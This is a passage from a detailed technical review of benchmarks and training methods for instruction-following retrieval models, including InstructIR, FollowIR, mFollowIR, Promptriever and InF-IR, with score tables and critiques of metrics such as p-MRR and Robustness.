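Velev's results also favour this explanation over one based on order alone. Velev describes adding the instruction after the query, but the scores for BM25, ColBERT, Contriever and GTR-large are all within about a point of those Oh and colleagues got with the instruction first. With the query first, ColBERT should have had a Robustness of about 36, judging by the order experiment, but it scored 14.2. Of the models in both studies, only INSTRUCTOR-large clearly matches the query-first result. Velev gave INSTRUCTOR a single general prompt for every dataset, which suggests that the user's instruction counted as part of the main text and so entered the average.

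A simple test would be to run INSTRUCTOR on the queries without the users' instructions. If its scores hardly changed from the instruction-first results, it had been making almost no use of the instructions.

Some other models are also designed to leave the instruction out of the average. Sentence Transformers' *Training with Prompts* names NV-Embed as an example, although the guide's author finds that models tend to perform better when the average includes the prompt.

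The two ways of entering a user's wish also test different abilities. Putting the wish in the main text gives the retriever more content to match, and InstructIR always contains a passage with that content. When the wish is an instruction in INSTRUCTOR's sense, it has to change how the model represents the query, which is closer to what people mean by following an instruction. INSTRUCTOR can match the added content, but these results show little sign that it can follow instructions in this way.

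### Shared words and reworded instructions

GPT-4 was supposed to avoid the scenario's keywords when it rewrote a passage, but BM25 still averaged 76.0, so many useful words remained. To see how much other retrievers relied on those words, Oh and colleagues removed every user whose passage BM25 had ranked in the top ten.

Average nDCG fell for every remaining retriever. It fell by 36 points for ColBERT, 25 for Contriever and 17 for E5-Mistral, which still scored about 69. Shared words had therefore made the benchmark easier for all of them, though E5-Mistral still found many passages that BM25 had missed.

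Robustness rose for every model, by 1 to 11 points. Oh and colleagues conclude that heavy reliance on shared words makes a retriever less robust. However, much of the rise could come from how they calculate the score. An average nDCG of 76.0 means that BM25 had the right passage in the top ten for at least 76% of users, so at most 24% of users were left, an average of fewer than two per original query. The lowest of two scores is usually higher than the lowest of eight. If the only users left for a query are those whose passages an instruction-blind ranker put third and sixth, its Robustness for that query rises from 31.5 to 35.6, although its ranking hasn't changed.

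In another test, Oh and colleagues picked one user for each query, had GPT-4 reword the instruction in five ways, and recorded each retriever's lowest score across the five versions. BM25 dropped by 20.5 points and ColBERT by 35.2. Most bi-encoders dropped less, and E5-Mistral was the steadiest. Some drop is likely for any retriever, because the lowest of five scores tends to be below a typical one. But the large drops for BM25 and ColBERT make sense, since a synonym can replace the word that linked the instruction to its passage.

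Steady performance alone proves little, as in the earlier rewording test on INSTRUCTOR, but E5-Mistral's high average nDCG shows that the model also responds to differences between users.

### The limits of machine-written users

InstructIR's users introduce themselves to the search engine at length, which most people don't do. Zhuang, Trinh and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Better Instruction Following Retrieval Models* that the instructions are almost nine times as long as the queries. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that real users' instructions are difficult to simulate automatically.

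The passages also describe their readers in a way that few real web pages do. The budget traveller's passage begins by addressing "thrifty explorers", and the student's mentions a "diligent academic explorer". To help the blogger who wants climate articles for children, a search engine would normally have to recognise that a text is simple enough for a child. But if the text mentions young readers, a retriever can find it by topic without judging its difficulty.

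InstructIR also has few passages that a user would object to. Zhuang and colleagues classify it as having no negative passages, and the alternatives to each correct passage are mainly those written for other users. These fit the query but don't necessarily violate anyone's instruction, as the traveller and the student show. A good score therefore shows that a retriever can find the closest match to a description, but not that it would exclude passages that break a firm limit such as "nothing technical".

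Finally, GPT-4 wrote the user descriptions and the passages, and also did the filtering. The benchmark contains only users whom GPT-4 could match to their own passages, so it may favour retrievers that use the same cues as GPT-4, including cues that people don't notice or care about.

### Current scores

The most recent large set of results is Velev's. These are some of the 33 retrievers:

| Retriever | Average nDCG@10 | Robustness@10 |
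|---|---|---|
| GritLM | 95.1 | 75.3 |
| LLM2Vec | 91.6 | 63.9 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 90.6 | 60.2 |
| GTE-large | 89.2 | 58.2 |
| INSTRUCTOR-large | 88.7 | 56.2 |
| Contriever | 84.8 | 47.4 |
| BM25 | 76.6 | 27.7 |

GritLM, which has the best scores on both measures, is a version of the language model Mistral 7B trained to produce vectors and to write text. Size alone doesn't determine the ranking, since EmbeddingGemma came fourth in Robustness with only about 300 million parameters. The list doesn't include E5-Mistral, TART or Promptriever, a retriever trained on per-query instructions.

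These scores are high compared with the human check. A person who picked the benchmark's answer 76.5% of the time and ranked it second in every other case would have an nDCG of 91.3. GritLM scored 95.1, even though it searched the whole collection and the people chose from only three passages. The human sample was small, but the best retriever now seems to agree with GPT-4's pairings more often than people do, so further gains in average nDCG may have little to do with serving users better.

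A retriever with a high score may also respond poorly to other kinds of instruction. GritLM, for example, had a p-MRR near zero in the earlier test with instructions about particular aspects of a topic. Conversely, SPARTA had the lowest Robustness of Velev's 33 retrievers, at 7.6, but the highest p-MRR on the FollowIR benchmark.

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-View Training for Instruction-Following Information Retrieval*, give a clearer example, because they trained the same small model on different data. They trained one version on a mixture of examples with and without instructions. They trained the other only on examples with instructions, and half of those examples reversed an earlier instruction so that the right and wrong documents changed places. InstructIR hardly distinguished the two models. On a version of it from a larger collection of tests, their average nDCG was 90.7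 and 90.8. But on instructions about document length from InfoSearch, another benchmark, the first model moved documents in the wrong direction, with a p-MRR of −27, and the second moved them in the right direction, with a p-MRR of 40.

The leading retrievers still differ in robustness, which is the main score for InstructIR in MTEB, a widely used collection of tests for embedding models. According to MTEB's *InstructionRetrieval*, results may differ unless the instruction comes first, followed by a separator and then the query. Because INSTRUCTOR's scores depend so much on the input format, results from different setups are hard to compare.

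InstructIR is also starting to be used as training data. Oh and colleagues released it purely as a test, but in *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO*, Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli (2026) trained rerankers on 8,915 of its 9,906 items and used the other 991 for validation. A high score on the full benchmark wouldn't be evidence that a model trained this way can generalise to new users, because nine in ten of the benchmark's users were in its training data.

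## FollowIR, where the definition of a relevant document narrows

InstructIR has few passages that a user would reject, and GPT-4 generated both its users and their passages. FollowIR, which Weller and colleagues released the same year, avoids both problems. Its documents are real news articles, and its instructions were written for people who judge search results professionally. Each test changes an instruction so that some relevant documents stop being relevant.

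### How assessors' instructions became a test

The instructions come from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared search tests that a US government institute has run since 1993. Research groups submit ranked lists of documents for a set of queries, and assessors mark documents as relevant or not. Each query comes with a "narrative" that defines what the assessors should count as relevant. The search systems normally receive only the query.

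One TREC query asks how the Channel Tunnel has affected the British economy and way of life. According to its narrative, documents about major changes to other transport links with the Continent are relevant, but documents about the tunnel's cost and construction schedule are not. About nine in ten narratives give specific conditions for relevance. Each narrative is an instruction for a single query, and Weller and colleagues reasoned that if assessors can apply these instructions, search models that follow instructions should be able to as well.

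A model can find most of the relevant documents from the query alone, so just giving it the narrative would be a poor test. Two expert annotators therefore edited each narrative, adding conditions that ruled out about half of the relevant documents. In an example from *mFollowIR* (Weller, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the benchmark in other languages, the query asks for articles about the health risks of Teflon. The original narrative says that Teflon's use "can be of any means", and the annotator changed this to require a use related to chemicals.

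The edits only narrow the definition of a relevant document, because broadening it would have meant rereading a collection of thousands to find newly relevant ones. When an edit added a condition, the annotators only had to recheck the documents that assessors had already marked as relevant. The finished benchmark has 104 queries from three TREC collections. Queries average 19 to 33 relevant documents each, depending on the collection, while InstructIR has one per user.

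The models rank a prepared pool of documents for each query. Each pool contains all the relevant documents, plus irrelevant ones that five retrievers, including TART and INSTRUCTOR, had ranked highly. In a full search, a weak retriever would miss many of the documents whose relevance changes, so each model would in effect be tested on different documents.

### p-MRR

Weller and colleagues' new score, p-MRR, considers only the documents that an edit made irrelevant. It compares each document's rank under the original instruction, $R_{\text{old}}$, with its rank under the edited one, $R_{\text{new}}$:

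$$\text{p-MRR} = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{R_{\text{old}}}{R_{\text{new}}} & \text{if the document falls or stays put,}\\[2ex] \dfrac{R_{\text{new}}}{R_{\text{old}}} - 1 & \text{if it rises.}\end{cases}$$

The paper's formula uses reciprocal ranks but gives the same values. The final score is an average over the documents for each query and then over the queries, usually multiplied by 100.

| Old rank | New rank | Calculation | Score |
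|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 − 2/8 | +0.75 |
| 8 | 2 | 2/8 − 1 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 − 1/2 | +0.50 |
| 50 | 100 | 1 − 50/100 | +0.50 |
| 99 | 100 | 1 − 99/100 | +0.01 |

A ranker that ignores instructions returns the same list both times and scores 0. The score is positive if the newly irrelevant documents tended to fall in the ranking, as they should, and negative if they tended to rise. A score near 0 is harder to interpret, because a model that moves half the documents the right way and half the wrong way can get the same score as one that moves nothing.

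Weller and colleagues designed p-MRR so that a fall from first place to second counts for more than a fall from 99th to 100th. But the score depends only on the ratio of the two ranks, so a fall from 50th to 100th, which few users would notice, counts as much as a fall from first to second. *Beyond Content Relevance* (2024), the paper that introduced InfoSearch, criticises p-MRR for giving too little emphasis to the top results.

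### Results by type of model

The table shows some of the models. Ranking quality is an average of nDCG@5 and mean average precision, which rewards placing all the relevant documents high in the list. Both metrics are computed with the original instructions.

| Model | Design | Training | Ranking quality | p-MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word matching | None | 13.2 | −2.1 |
| Contriever | Bi-encoder | Search, no instructions | 19.3 | −3.8 |
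| MonoT5-3B | Reranker | Search, no instructions | 20.7 | +2.5 |
| TART (retriever version) | Bi-encoder | Search, task-level instructions | 16.5 | −5.0 |
| INSTRUCTOR-base | Bi-encoder | Search, task-level instructions | 18.3 | −4.4 |
| E5-Mistral | Bi-encoder | Search, task-level instructions | 23.1 | −3.5 |
| GritLM | Bi-encoder | Search, task-level instructions, and writing | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| TART (reranker version) | Reranker | Search, task-level instructions | 18.1 | +1.4 |
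| Llama-2-7B-chat | Reranker | Instruction tuning, no search | 4.5 | +1.7 |
| FLAN-T5-large | Reranker | Instruction tuning, no search | 11.4 | +4.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Reranker | Instruction tuning, no search | 23.4 | +10.1 |

Training on task-level instructions brought no visible benefit. Of the eight search models trained this way, six had negative scores, GritLM scored about 0, and only TART's reranker had a positive score. Six of the seven models without instruction training also had negative scores. The average score was −2.5 with instruction training and −2.0 without it.

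Comparing tuned retrievers with the models they started from gives similar results. TART's retriever scored slightly worse than its base model, Contriever. In Velev's later tests, INSTRUCTOR-large scored −3.1 and its base model, GTR-large, scored −5.3, so the tuned model did slightly better but still moved documents in the wrong direction.

The instruction-tuned language models all had positive scores without any training for search. Weller and colleagues used them as rerankers, asking them whether each document was relevant and comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false". Mistral-7B-Instruct stood out because it also ranked documents about as well as E5-Mistral.

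The smaller positive scores are less convincing because some of these models could hardly rank at all. The same caution applies to Velev's tests, where SPARTA had the top p-MRR, at only +6.3, but was one of the weakest rankers. Of the 33 retrievers, 22 had negative scores.

Some newer retrievers do much better. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports leaderboard scores of −2.7 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and +5.2 for Gemini Embedding, and +11.6 for its own 4-billion-parameter model. Smaller models can also succeed, although Weller and colleagues had concluded that success generally required more than 3 billion parameters or an instruction-tuned language model with no search training. The smallest Qwen3 embedding model scored +5.1 with 0.6 billion parameters, and the model that Zeng and colleagues trained on pairs of opposite instructions scored +8.3 with 305 million.

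Differences of a few points between studies may mean little. GritLM scored 0.0 in the original paper, +3.5 on the leaderboard and +5.5 in Velev's tests. Velev attributes the difference from the original score to the prompt's wording.

### Whether search training erodes instruction following

E5-Mistral and Mistral-7B-Instruct both come from the Mistral 7B family, yet their p-MRR scores are 13.6 points apart. One explanation is that language models lose some of their ability to follow instructions when they are trained for search. This is plausible because ordinary search training rewards matching the topic and seldom includes cases where a detailed instruction changes the answer.

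However, E5-Mistral is a bi-encoder and Mistral-7B-Instruct was used as a reranker, so they differ in more than training. GritLM can do both jobs with the same trained model, and its p-MRR was 0.0 as a bi-encoder and +6.0 as a reranker. The way a model is used can therefore shift p-MRR by several points without any change in training. The higher p-MRR didn't make GritLM a better search tool, because its ranking quality fell from 24.6 as a bi-encoder to 9.9 as a reranker.

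A comparison between two rerankers avoids this problem. FLAN-T5-large, which had no search training, scored +4.7, while TART's reranker, which started from a larger FLAN-T5, scored +1.4. That fits the erosion explanation. But FLAN-T5-base, also without search training, scored only +0.6, so the size difference could matter as much as the training.

A loss of instruction-following ability also can't explain every negative score. INSTRUCTOR is derived from T5, a language model without instruction tuning, so it had little of that ability to lose.

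Later experiments suggest that what a model's search training contains matters more than whether it had any. In *GEM*, Shen and Macdonald (2026) started from an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. A version they trained purely as a bi-encoder, on data that included instructions for individual queries, scored +6.8. Their main model, GEM, learned to write out its reasoning about what the user wants before producing a vector. It scored +11.7, or +9.5 with the reasoning turned off.

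Shen and Macdonald also trained a version on GEM's data without the part of the objective that preserves the ability to write. Search training destroyed that ability, and the model produced repetitive text or a mixture of languages. But when they supplied the reasoning that GEM had written, it still responded well to instructions, scoring +12.5, slightly more than GEM itself.

Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of ordinary search data more directly. They trained one model on 480,000 examples with instructions, and another on 440,000 of these plus 440,000 without instructions. The two models had almost the same p-MRR on FollowIR, at 5.2 and 5.3, but the one trained on mixed data did worse on the InfoSearch length test described earlier. Ordinary search data may therefore weaken some kinds of instruction following more than others.

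A retriever can also learn to follow instructions after its search training. Zhuang and colleagues took E5-base-v2, which had a p-MRR of −3.9 in the original FollowIR results, and trained it further on examples with instructions. In their tests, this raised its p-MRR by 8.2 points.

### Keywords and length

A model that ignored instructions would score 0. Weller and colleagues attribute the negative scores to keyword matching. If an annotator edits the Channel Tunnel narrative to exclude articles about ferries, the added word "ferries" can move those articles up the ranking.

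To test this explanation, Weller and colleagues added keywords, a short instruction, or the full narrative to the query and compared the results with those for the query alone. Models that followed instructions poorly did better with keywords or a short instruction than with the full narrative, while models that followed instructions well generally benefited from the extra detail. Weller and colleagues conclude that the weaker models search for keywords and are unused to long instructions.

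GPT-4 wrote the short instructions, following a prompt to describe only the general task and leave out anything specific to the query. When a retriever did worse with the full narrative, the cause could have been the added length or the conditions missing from the short version, and this experiment can't fully separate the two.

In a second experiment, on three ordinary search datasets covering finance, scientific claims and medicine, Weller and colleagues replaced the usual short instructions with a few keywords, such as "medicine relevant". Ranking quality changed by no more than one point in 19 of 30 comparisons, including all six for the two INSTRUCTOR models. Those two models apparently used little information from the full sentences beyond what the keywords provided.

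E5-Mistral was an exception, losing 5.1 points on scientific claims and 6.5 on finance. It may have made more use of the full sentence, or it may just have handled the unfamiliar fragments badly.

Detailed instructions could also make ordinary search results worse. Weller and colleagues ran seven retrievers on the full TREC collections, first with the query alone and then with the original narrative, which describes in more detail what the user wanted. All four retrievers trained with task-level instructions did worse with the narrative on all three collections. TART's score on one collection fell from 25.5 to 15.4.

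Shen and Macdonald's results also fit the keyword explanation. They added the reasoning that GEM writes, which can include what not to retrieve, to the queries of four other retrievers. The p-MRR of three of them fell, with ReasonIR-8B, a retriever trained on difficult queries, going from −0.4 to −2.9. The added text may have helped GEM exclude documents while giving the other retrievers more words to match.

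### FollowIR-7B

Weller and colleagues also trained a reranker on instructions of this kind. They gathered 1,836 queries and narratives from TREC tests outside the benchmark, then built the training set in three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 wrote relevant and irrelevant documents for each narrative.
2. Mistral-7B-Instruct judged these documents, and the team kept only the ones on which its verdict matched the intended label.
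3. The team balanced the relevant and irrelevant examples, which left about 1,800 examples covering roughly 1,200 queries.

They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on this set to make FollowIR-7B, which took about six hours on one processor.

| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | FollowIR-7B |
|---|---|---|
| FollowIR ranking quality | 23.4 | 24.8 |
| FollowIR p-MRR | +10.1 | +12.2 |
| InstructIR average nDCG@10 | 63.1 | 81.3 |
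| InstructIR Robustness@10 | 35.3 | 71.5 |

The model that FollowIR-7B started from already had most of its p-MRR, and the new training added only 2.1 points. The filtering may have limited the gain, because it removed every example that Mistral misjudged. The remaining examples could make Mistral's existing judgements more consistent, but few of them showed distinctions Mistral couldn't already make.

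The same training data also helped a weaker starting model. A version built on Llama-3-8B rose from 0.03 to 5.1, although it ranked documents much worse than the Mistral version.

The improvement on InstructIR was much larger. Robustness doubled; this score depends on the worst-served user for each query. TREC narratives define which facts make a document relevant and seldom describe the searcher, so the benefit carried over to a different kind of per-query instruction.

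But Mistral had never been trained to rank documents, and any training on relevant and irrelevant examples might have helped it. Weller and colleagues would have needed to train a second model on similar documents, without the narratives, to find out how much the instructions contributed.

FollowIR-7B also follows some kinds of instructions better than others. *Every Clause Counts* reports that it scored 47.7 on InfoSearch for instructions about keywords but −2.3 for instructions about the intended audience. A negative score means that the ranking moved the wrong way. The model would probably help a user who wants documents that mention a particular term, but it might not help someone looking for a text that children can understand.

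### Limits of the benchmark

Because FollowIR's instructions only become narrower, the correct response is always to move some documents down the ranking. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a model would move a document back up if the user relaxed a condition, or swap the order of two documents if the user asked for the opposite.

A model could also score well if the edited instruction confused it and made its ranking worse. The newly irrelevant documents were relevant before the edit, so a good ranker will have placed many of them near the top, and most would fall if it then ranked them at random. For example, a document that starts in fifth place and lands at random in a pool of 100 would score about +0.78 on average.

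Ranking quality wouldn't reveal this, since Weller and colleagues report it only for the original instructions. The edits are short, so a complete breakdown is unlikely. But most of the scores are within five points of 0, so even a slight effect of this kind could matter.

The prepared pool makes the task easier than real search, because every relevant document is already in it. A retriever that ranks the pool correctly might still fail to find those documents among millions.

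The instructions are also unlike most users' preferences. They come from real search evaluations, but were written to keep assessors consistent and mostly concern facts that a document must or must not contain. A model could follow them well without being able to choose between a children's article and a scientific paper on the same facts.

### Results in Russian, Chinese and Persian

mFollowIR applies the same method to 123 queries: 43 with Chinese documents, 40 with Russian and 40 with Persian. Annotators narrowed the instructions in English, and native or fluent speakers translated the changes. Weller and colleagues then tested models with English instructions and with instructions in the documents' own language. These are some of the p-MRR scores, averaged over the three languages:

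| Model | Design | English instructions | Instructions in the documents' language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever (Llama 3.1 version) | Bi-encoder | +10.4 | +5.2 |
| FollowIR-7B | Reranker | +7.6 | +7.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Reranker | +5.4 | +4.5 |
| mT5-13B | Reranker | +3.3 | +5.9 |
| GritLM | Bi-encoder | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| E5-Mistral | Bi-encoder | +1.0 | −0.9 |
| Multilingual E5-large | Bi-encoder | −3.4 | −4.6 |

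The pattern resembles the English results. Most bi-encoders scored around 0 or below, and the only ones clearly above 0 were the two versions of Promptriever, which were trained on per-query instructions. FollowIR-7B kept its lead over Mistral on average, but it scored −1.1 on Persian documents with English instructions. It also ranked documents much less accurately than the best rerankers trained for search.

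mT5-13B's result is another reason to doubt that search training explains the gap between bi-encoders and language models. This reranker was trained on ordinary search data in several languages, but when the instructions were in the documents' language, it scored higher than Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no search training.

Promptriever's score halved when the instructions were not in English. Weller and colleagues think this is because it was trained on English data. Its training still let it apply English instructions to documents in three other languages, and with English instructions it did better than any of the rerankers.

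## Promptriever and training on an instruction for each query

Promptriever did better on mFollowIR than the retrievers trained on task descriptions, but its training data differed from theirs in other ways besides the instructions. A fairer test would change only the instructions. Weller, Van Durme and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Promptriever*. They trained several retrievers from the same language model, on the same number of examples, and varied the instructions that came with the queries.

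Promptriever's baseline is RepLLaMA, a bi-encoder built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and trained on about 491,000 MS MARCO queries without instructions. Promptriever uses the same queries and passages, and nearly all the same settings.

### Writing the instructions and the negatives

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 wrote an instruction for each query. It was given the query and the correct passage, and was prompted to make the request more specific while keeping that passage relevant. For a query about which type of volcanic eruption nobody has seen, it added that the user also wants to know how that type of volcano forms.

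About a quarter of the instructions are in the voice of a particular person, such as a history teacher preparing a lesson on the Pledge of Allegiance. Others exclude something or give background. The instructions average 103 words, and the longest has 374.

The team then used FollowIR-7B, the reranker described earlier, to check whether each original passage was still relevant given the instruction. The model classified about 15% of the passages as no longer relevant, and the team replaced these with new passages written by GPT-4o.

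In the other 85% of cases, the passage that was correct for the bare query is still correct once the instruction is added, so a model can rank it first without using the instruction. Weller and colleagues therefore added instruction negatives, which are passages that fit the query but violate the instruction. For the volcano query, this could be a passage that names the right type of eruption but leaves out how the volcano forms.

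MS MARCO has too few good passages per query to supply such negatives, so GPT-4o generated them. For each query and instruction, it produced one passage that satisfied both and three that satisfied only the query. A negative could omit something the user wanted, address the wrong sense of an ambiguous query, or include something the user had ruled out. On average only two of the three were valid, and FollowIR-7B filtered out the rest. In a small check, FollowIR-7B's labels matched those of human judges 84% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 75% of the time.

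### The ablation

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces parts of a method to find out what each part contributes. Weller and colleagues trained these versions:

| Instructions in training | InstructIR average nDCG@10 | InstructIR Robustness@10 | FollowIR p-MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (RepLLaMA) | 85.7 | 50.2 | −3.1 |
| None, but with the query repeated to the length of an instruction | 85.4 | 49.2 | −3.1 |
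| Generic task descriptions | 63.1 | 32.4 | −3.0 |
| Instructions swapped between queries | 48.6 | 27.0 | −0.9 |
| Each query's own instruction | 91.9 | 63.3 | +5.7 |
| Own instruction, plus instruction negatives | 91.5 | 62.0 | +8.8 |
| The same, with twice the data (Promptriever) | 92.1 | 63.1 | +11.2 |

Every version except the first and last was trained on a dataset the same size as RepLLaMA's. Half of the examples were ordinary MS MARCO queries, and half had the added text.

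Repeating the query tests whether training on longer inputs is enough to improve a retriever. It made almost no difference, so length doesn't explain the gains further down the table.

Training with the generic descriptions is this experiment's version of task-level training. Each query came with one of 50 descriptions that would suit any search, such as "Retrieve relevant passages" or "Find answer-containing text". The resulting model had about the same p-MRR as RepLLaMA, but its Robustness was 18 points lower.

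A likely reason for the drop is that these descriptions don't help identify the correct passage. A model trained on them gains no accuracy from using the text after the query, and may learn to discount it. InstructIR puts a user's job and wishes in the same place, so the model may discount those too. With eight users per query, a ranker that ignores instructions could score at most 31.5 on Robustness, and this model scores only slightly higher, at 32.4.

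The swapped instructions had the same vocabulary, length and style as the real ones, but each came with the wrong query. A question about volcanoes might come with the history teacher's request for documents about the Pledge of Allegiance. Following such an instruction would lead to the wrong passage, so the model had to learn to ignore it. After this training, the model behaved much like a ranker that ignores instructions, with a p-MRR near 0 and a Robustness of 27.0.

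The average nDCG scores for these two versions, 63.1 and 48.6, may be copying errors, because the paper gives the same figures elsewhere for Mistral-7B-Instruct and INSTRUCTOR-XL. The Robustness scores don't repeat another model's figures.

Both versions trained on the same instructions, so comparing them isolates the effect of matching each instruction to its own query. Matching raised Robustness by 36 points and p-MRR by 6.6 over the version with swapped instructions. But the swapped instructions had done some harm, which makes this gap larger. RepLLaMA is a fairer baseline, and training on matching instructions raised Robustness by 13.1 points and p-MRR by 8.8 over it.

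### Why the model used instructions it could have ignored

The version trained on matching instructions had no instruction negatives, so it could have ignored the instructions. But it scored a p-MRR of +5.7, and a retriever that ignored instructions would have scored 0. This contradicts a footnote in which Weller and colleagues write that models in this setting ignore the instructions.

The model could do without the instructions, but they probably made training easier. Llama 3 was given the correct passage when it wrote each instruction, so the instruction hints at what that passage contains, which a generic description can't do. In the earlier example of the training loss, if those hints widen the gap in score from 0.02 to 0.04, the loss falls from 0.13 to 0.02.

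Some instructions also mention topics to avoid. One user planning a drive through Montana isn't interested in "motorcycle helmets, natural arches, or teething symptoms". This list probably comes from irrelevant passages in Llama 3's prompt. If the same passages were negatives in training, Promptriever would have learned that not every word in an instruction is a search term. Weller and colleagues attributed other retrievers' negative p-MRR on FollowIR to the mistake of treating excluded words as search terms.

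Adding instruction negatives raised p-MRR by another 3.1 points and lowered Robustness by 1.3. We should roughly expect this, because instruction negatives train a model in the skill FollowIR tests, while InstructIR has few passages that violate an instruction. Still, matching instructions alone accounted for about three-quarters of the total gain in p-MRR at this training set size.

The experiment has an important limit as a test of task-level training. All its queries come from one dataset, so the generic descriptions didn't distinguish between tasks. INSTRUCTOR and TART trained on many tasks, where a description helps identify the right kind of document. The ablation shows that adding uninformative descriptions doesn't help, but a varied set of task descriptions might teach a model more.

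The two benchmarks also resemble Promptriever's training data. InstructIR takes its queries from MS MARCO and gives them imaginary users, as many of Promptriever's instructions do. FollowIR's narratives often state what "a relevant document" must contain, as do many of the instructions Llama 3 wrote. Promptriever clearly learned to follow new instructions, but most were of kinds already in its training data.

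### Results with other base models

Weller and colleagues repeated the full Promptriever training with other language models:

| Base model | InstructIR average nDCG@10 | InstructIR Robustness@10 | FollowIR p-MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 92.1 | 63.1 | +11.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 90.3 | 58.8 | +11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.5 | 41.6 | +11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 89.9 | 57.8 | +9.8 |

The p-MRR scores are within 2 points of each other, but Robustness varies by more than 21. With Llama 3.1 it is 41.6, lower than RepLLaMA's 50.2. Weller and colleagues didn't train a version of Llama 3.1 without instructions, so we can't tell whether the instructions helped or harmed it. They used settings chosen for Llama 2 for every version, and expect that adjusting these would improve the others.

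The ablation used only Llama 2, so the 13-point gain in Robustness might not carry over to other models. The p-MRR gain looks more dependable, although Shen and Macdonald's bi-encoder scored only +6.8 after training on 320,000 of Promptriever's examples.

Most of Promptriever's ability to follow instructions must have come from its search training. Weller and colleagues describe their method as maintaining the language model's existing ability, but they used the base version of Llama 2, which had no instruction tuning and so had little ability to maintain.

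Starting from an instruction-tuned model raised the Robustness of the Llama 3.1 version by 16 points but lowered its p-MRR by 1.5. Zhuang and colleagues trained three small language models for search, each in a plain and an instruction-tuned version, and the p-MRR scores within each pair differed by at most 0.4 points. Ordinary instruction tuning seems to give a bi-encoder little advantage in following search instructions once it has been trained on them directly.

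### Promptriever with general instructions

Training on per-query instructions didn't make Promptriever worse at ordinary search. Without any instruction, it averaged 55.0 on the BEIR benchmarks, and RepLLaMA averaged 54.9.

Weller and colleagues then added ten general prompts to the queries, such as "Think carefully about relevance" and one that promised a $1,000 tip. With the best prompt for each dataset, Promptriever's average rose to 56.4, while RepLLaMA's fell by 0.1 and BM25's by 5.0. Choosing the best prompt after the test inflates a model's score, but the effect here seems to have been small. On six of the seven datasets where the team could choose a prompt in advance using ten example queries, they picked the one that turned out best.

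The gain shows that Promptriever can benefit from added text that only worsens RepLLaMA's results. It isn't evidence that Promptriever follows individual users' preferences, because none of these prompts includes any.

A later test used instructions that describe the task. Killingback and Zamani (2025), in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks*, collected eight difficult search tasks, such as matching patients to clinical trials and finding theorems that help to solve a maths problem. Each task had a one-sentence instruction. They tested a version of Promptriever built on an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model alongside other retrievers:

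| Retriever | Search training | Average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| GTE Qwen 7B | Large and varied, with instructions | 0.346 |
| Promptriever | MS MARCO, with per-query instructions | 0.318 |
| Lion DS 8B | MS MARCO, no instructions | 0.179 |
| BM25 | None | 0.128 |

Killingback and Zamani then replaced every task's instruction with "Given a query, find relevant documents" for Promptriever and two GTE Qwen models, all trained with instructions. All three got worse on average, with GTE Qwen 7B losing the most. But Promptriever improved on more tasks than either of the others, and its average fell by only about 0.015. The share of relevant documents in its top 1,000 rose slightly.

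Little of Promptriever's large lead over Lion therefore comes from the task instructions it received during the test, since it would still have scored about 0.30 without them. Killingback and Zamani suggest that instruction negatives may have taught it to judge relevance more finely in general. The two models also differ in that Lion started from a language model without instruction tuning and used a different training objective.

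Promptriever may also have made little use of the instructions because they were so short. Its training instructions were much longer and more specific, while the GTE models trained on something closer to these one-sentence descriptions. If so, generalising is a problem in both directions, and a model trained on per-query instructions may gain little from a task-level one. Most of the eight tasks also put the important details in the query, such as a patient's medical history, so the instruction had little to add.

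One of the tasks tests exclusions and other logical conditions in short queries, such as a request for films of either of two kinds. Promptriever scored 0.194 on it, slightly below BM25's 0.197, even though about a quarter of its training instructions were written to exclude something. Training on exclusions in long instructions doesn't seem to have helped much with conditions in a short query.

### InF-IR

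Promptriever's training data has only one instruction per query, so the model never had to give different answers to two people who typed the same query. It fails when two instructions reverse a relation, which is the case Wu and Zhang test.

With only one instruction per query, a model may also be able to tell the right passage from the wrong one without using the instruction. In Promptriever's data, GPT-4o wrote all the instruction negatives, while most of the correct passages are real web text. A model could therefore lower its loss by giving lower scores to passages that sound like GPT-4o. That wouldn't explain the gain on FollowIR, where the documents are news articles, but it could make the negatives less useful in training.

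InF-IR, a training set that Zhuang and colleagues released in 2025, varies both the instruction and the query. They took 38,759 pairs of queries and passages from MS MARCO, less than a tenth as many as Promptriever used, and built each example in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction that tied the query more closely to its passage.
2. It made two altered versions, one with a different instruction and the same query, and one with a different query and the same instruction. Each version came with a new passage.
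3. Another model, o3-mini, tried to pick the right passage for the original and for both altered versions. The team kept only the examples for which it gave consistent, unambiguous answers.

Filtering mattered. Models trained on the larger, unfiltered set did worse.

Training on InF-IR raised the p-MRR of E5-base-v2 to +5.1 and that of the larger E5-large-v2 to +6.2, an average gain of about 8.2 points. Zhuang and colleagues didn't train the same retrievers on these passages without the instructions, so part of the gain could come from something other than the instructions. But ranking quality on FollowIR rose by less than half a point for both models, which suggests that they mainly became more responsive to instructions rather than better at search in general.

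The usual loss trains a model to pick the passage that fits a given instruction. The altered instructions also make the reverse possible, and Zhuang and colleagues trained models to pick the instruction that fits a given passage. Used alone, this reverse loss gave all seven models they tested a negative p-MRR. Combining the two in a single loss gave a higher p-MRR than the usual loss for four models, a lower one for two and the same for one, so the benefit is uncertain.

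### Dual-view training

To make the pairs of opposite instructions, Zeng and colleagues took Promptriever examples that had an instruction negative and had a large Qwen3 model write a new instruction that swapped the roles of the negative and the correct passage. For example, if the original instruction was to find something about climate change that a child could read, the new one might be to find technical detail. One annotator checked 100 of the new instructions and found more than 99% usable.

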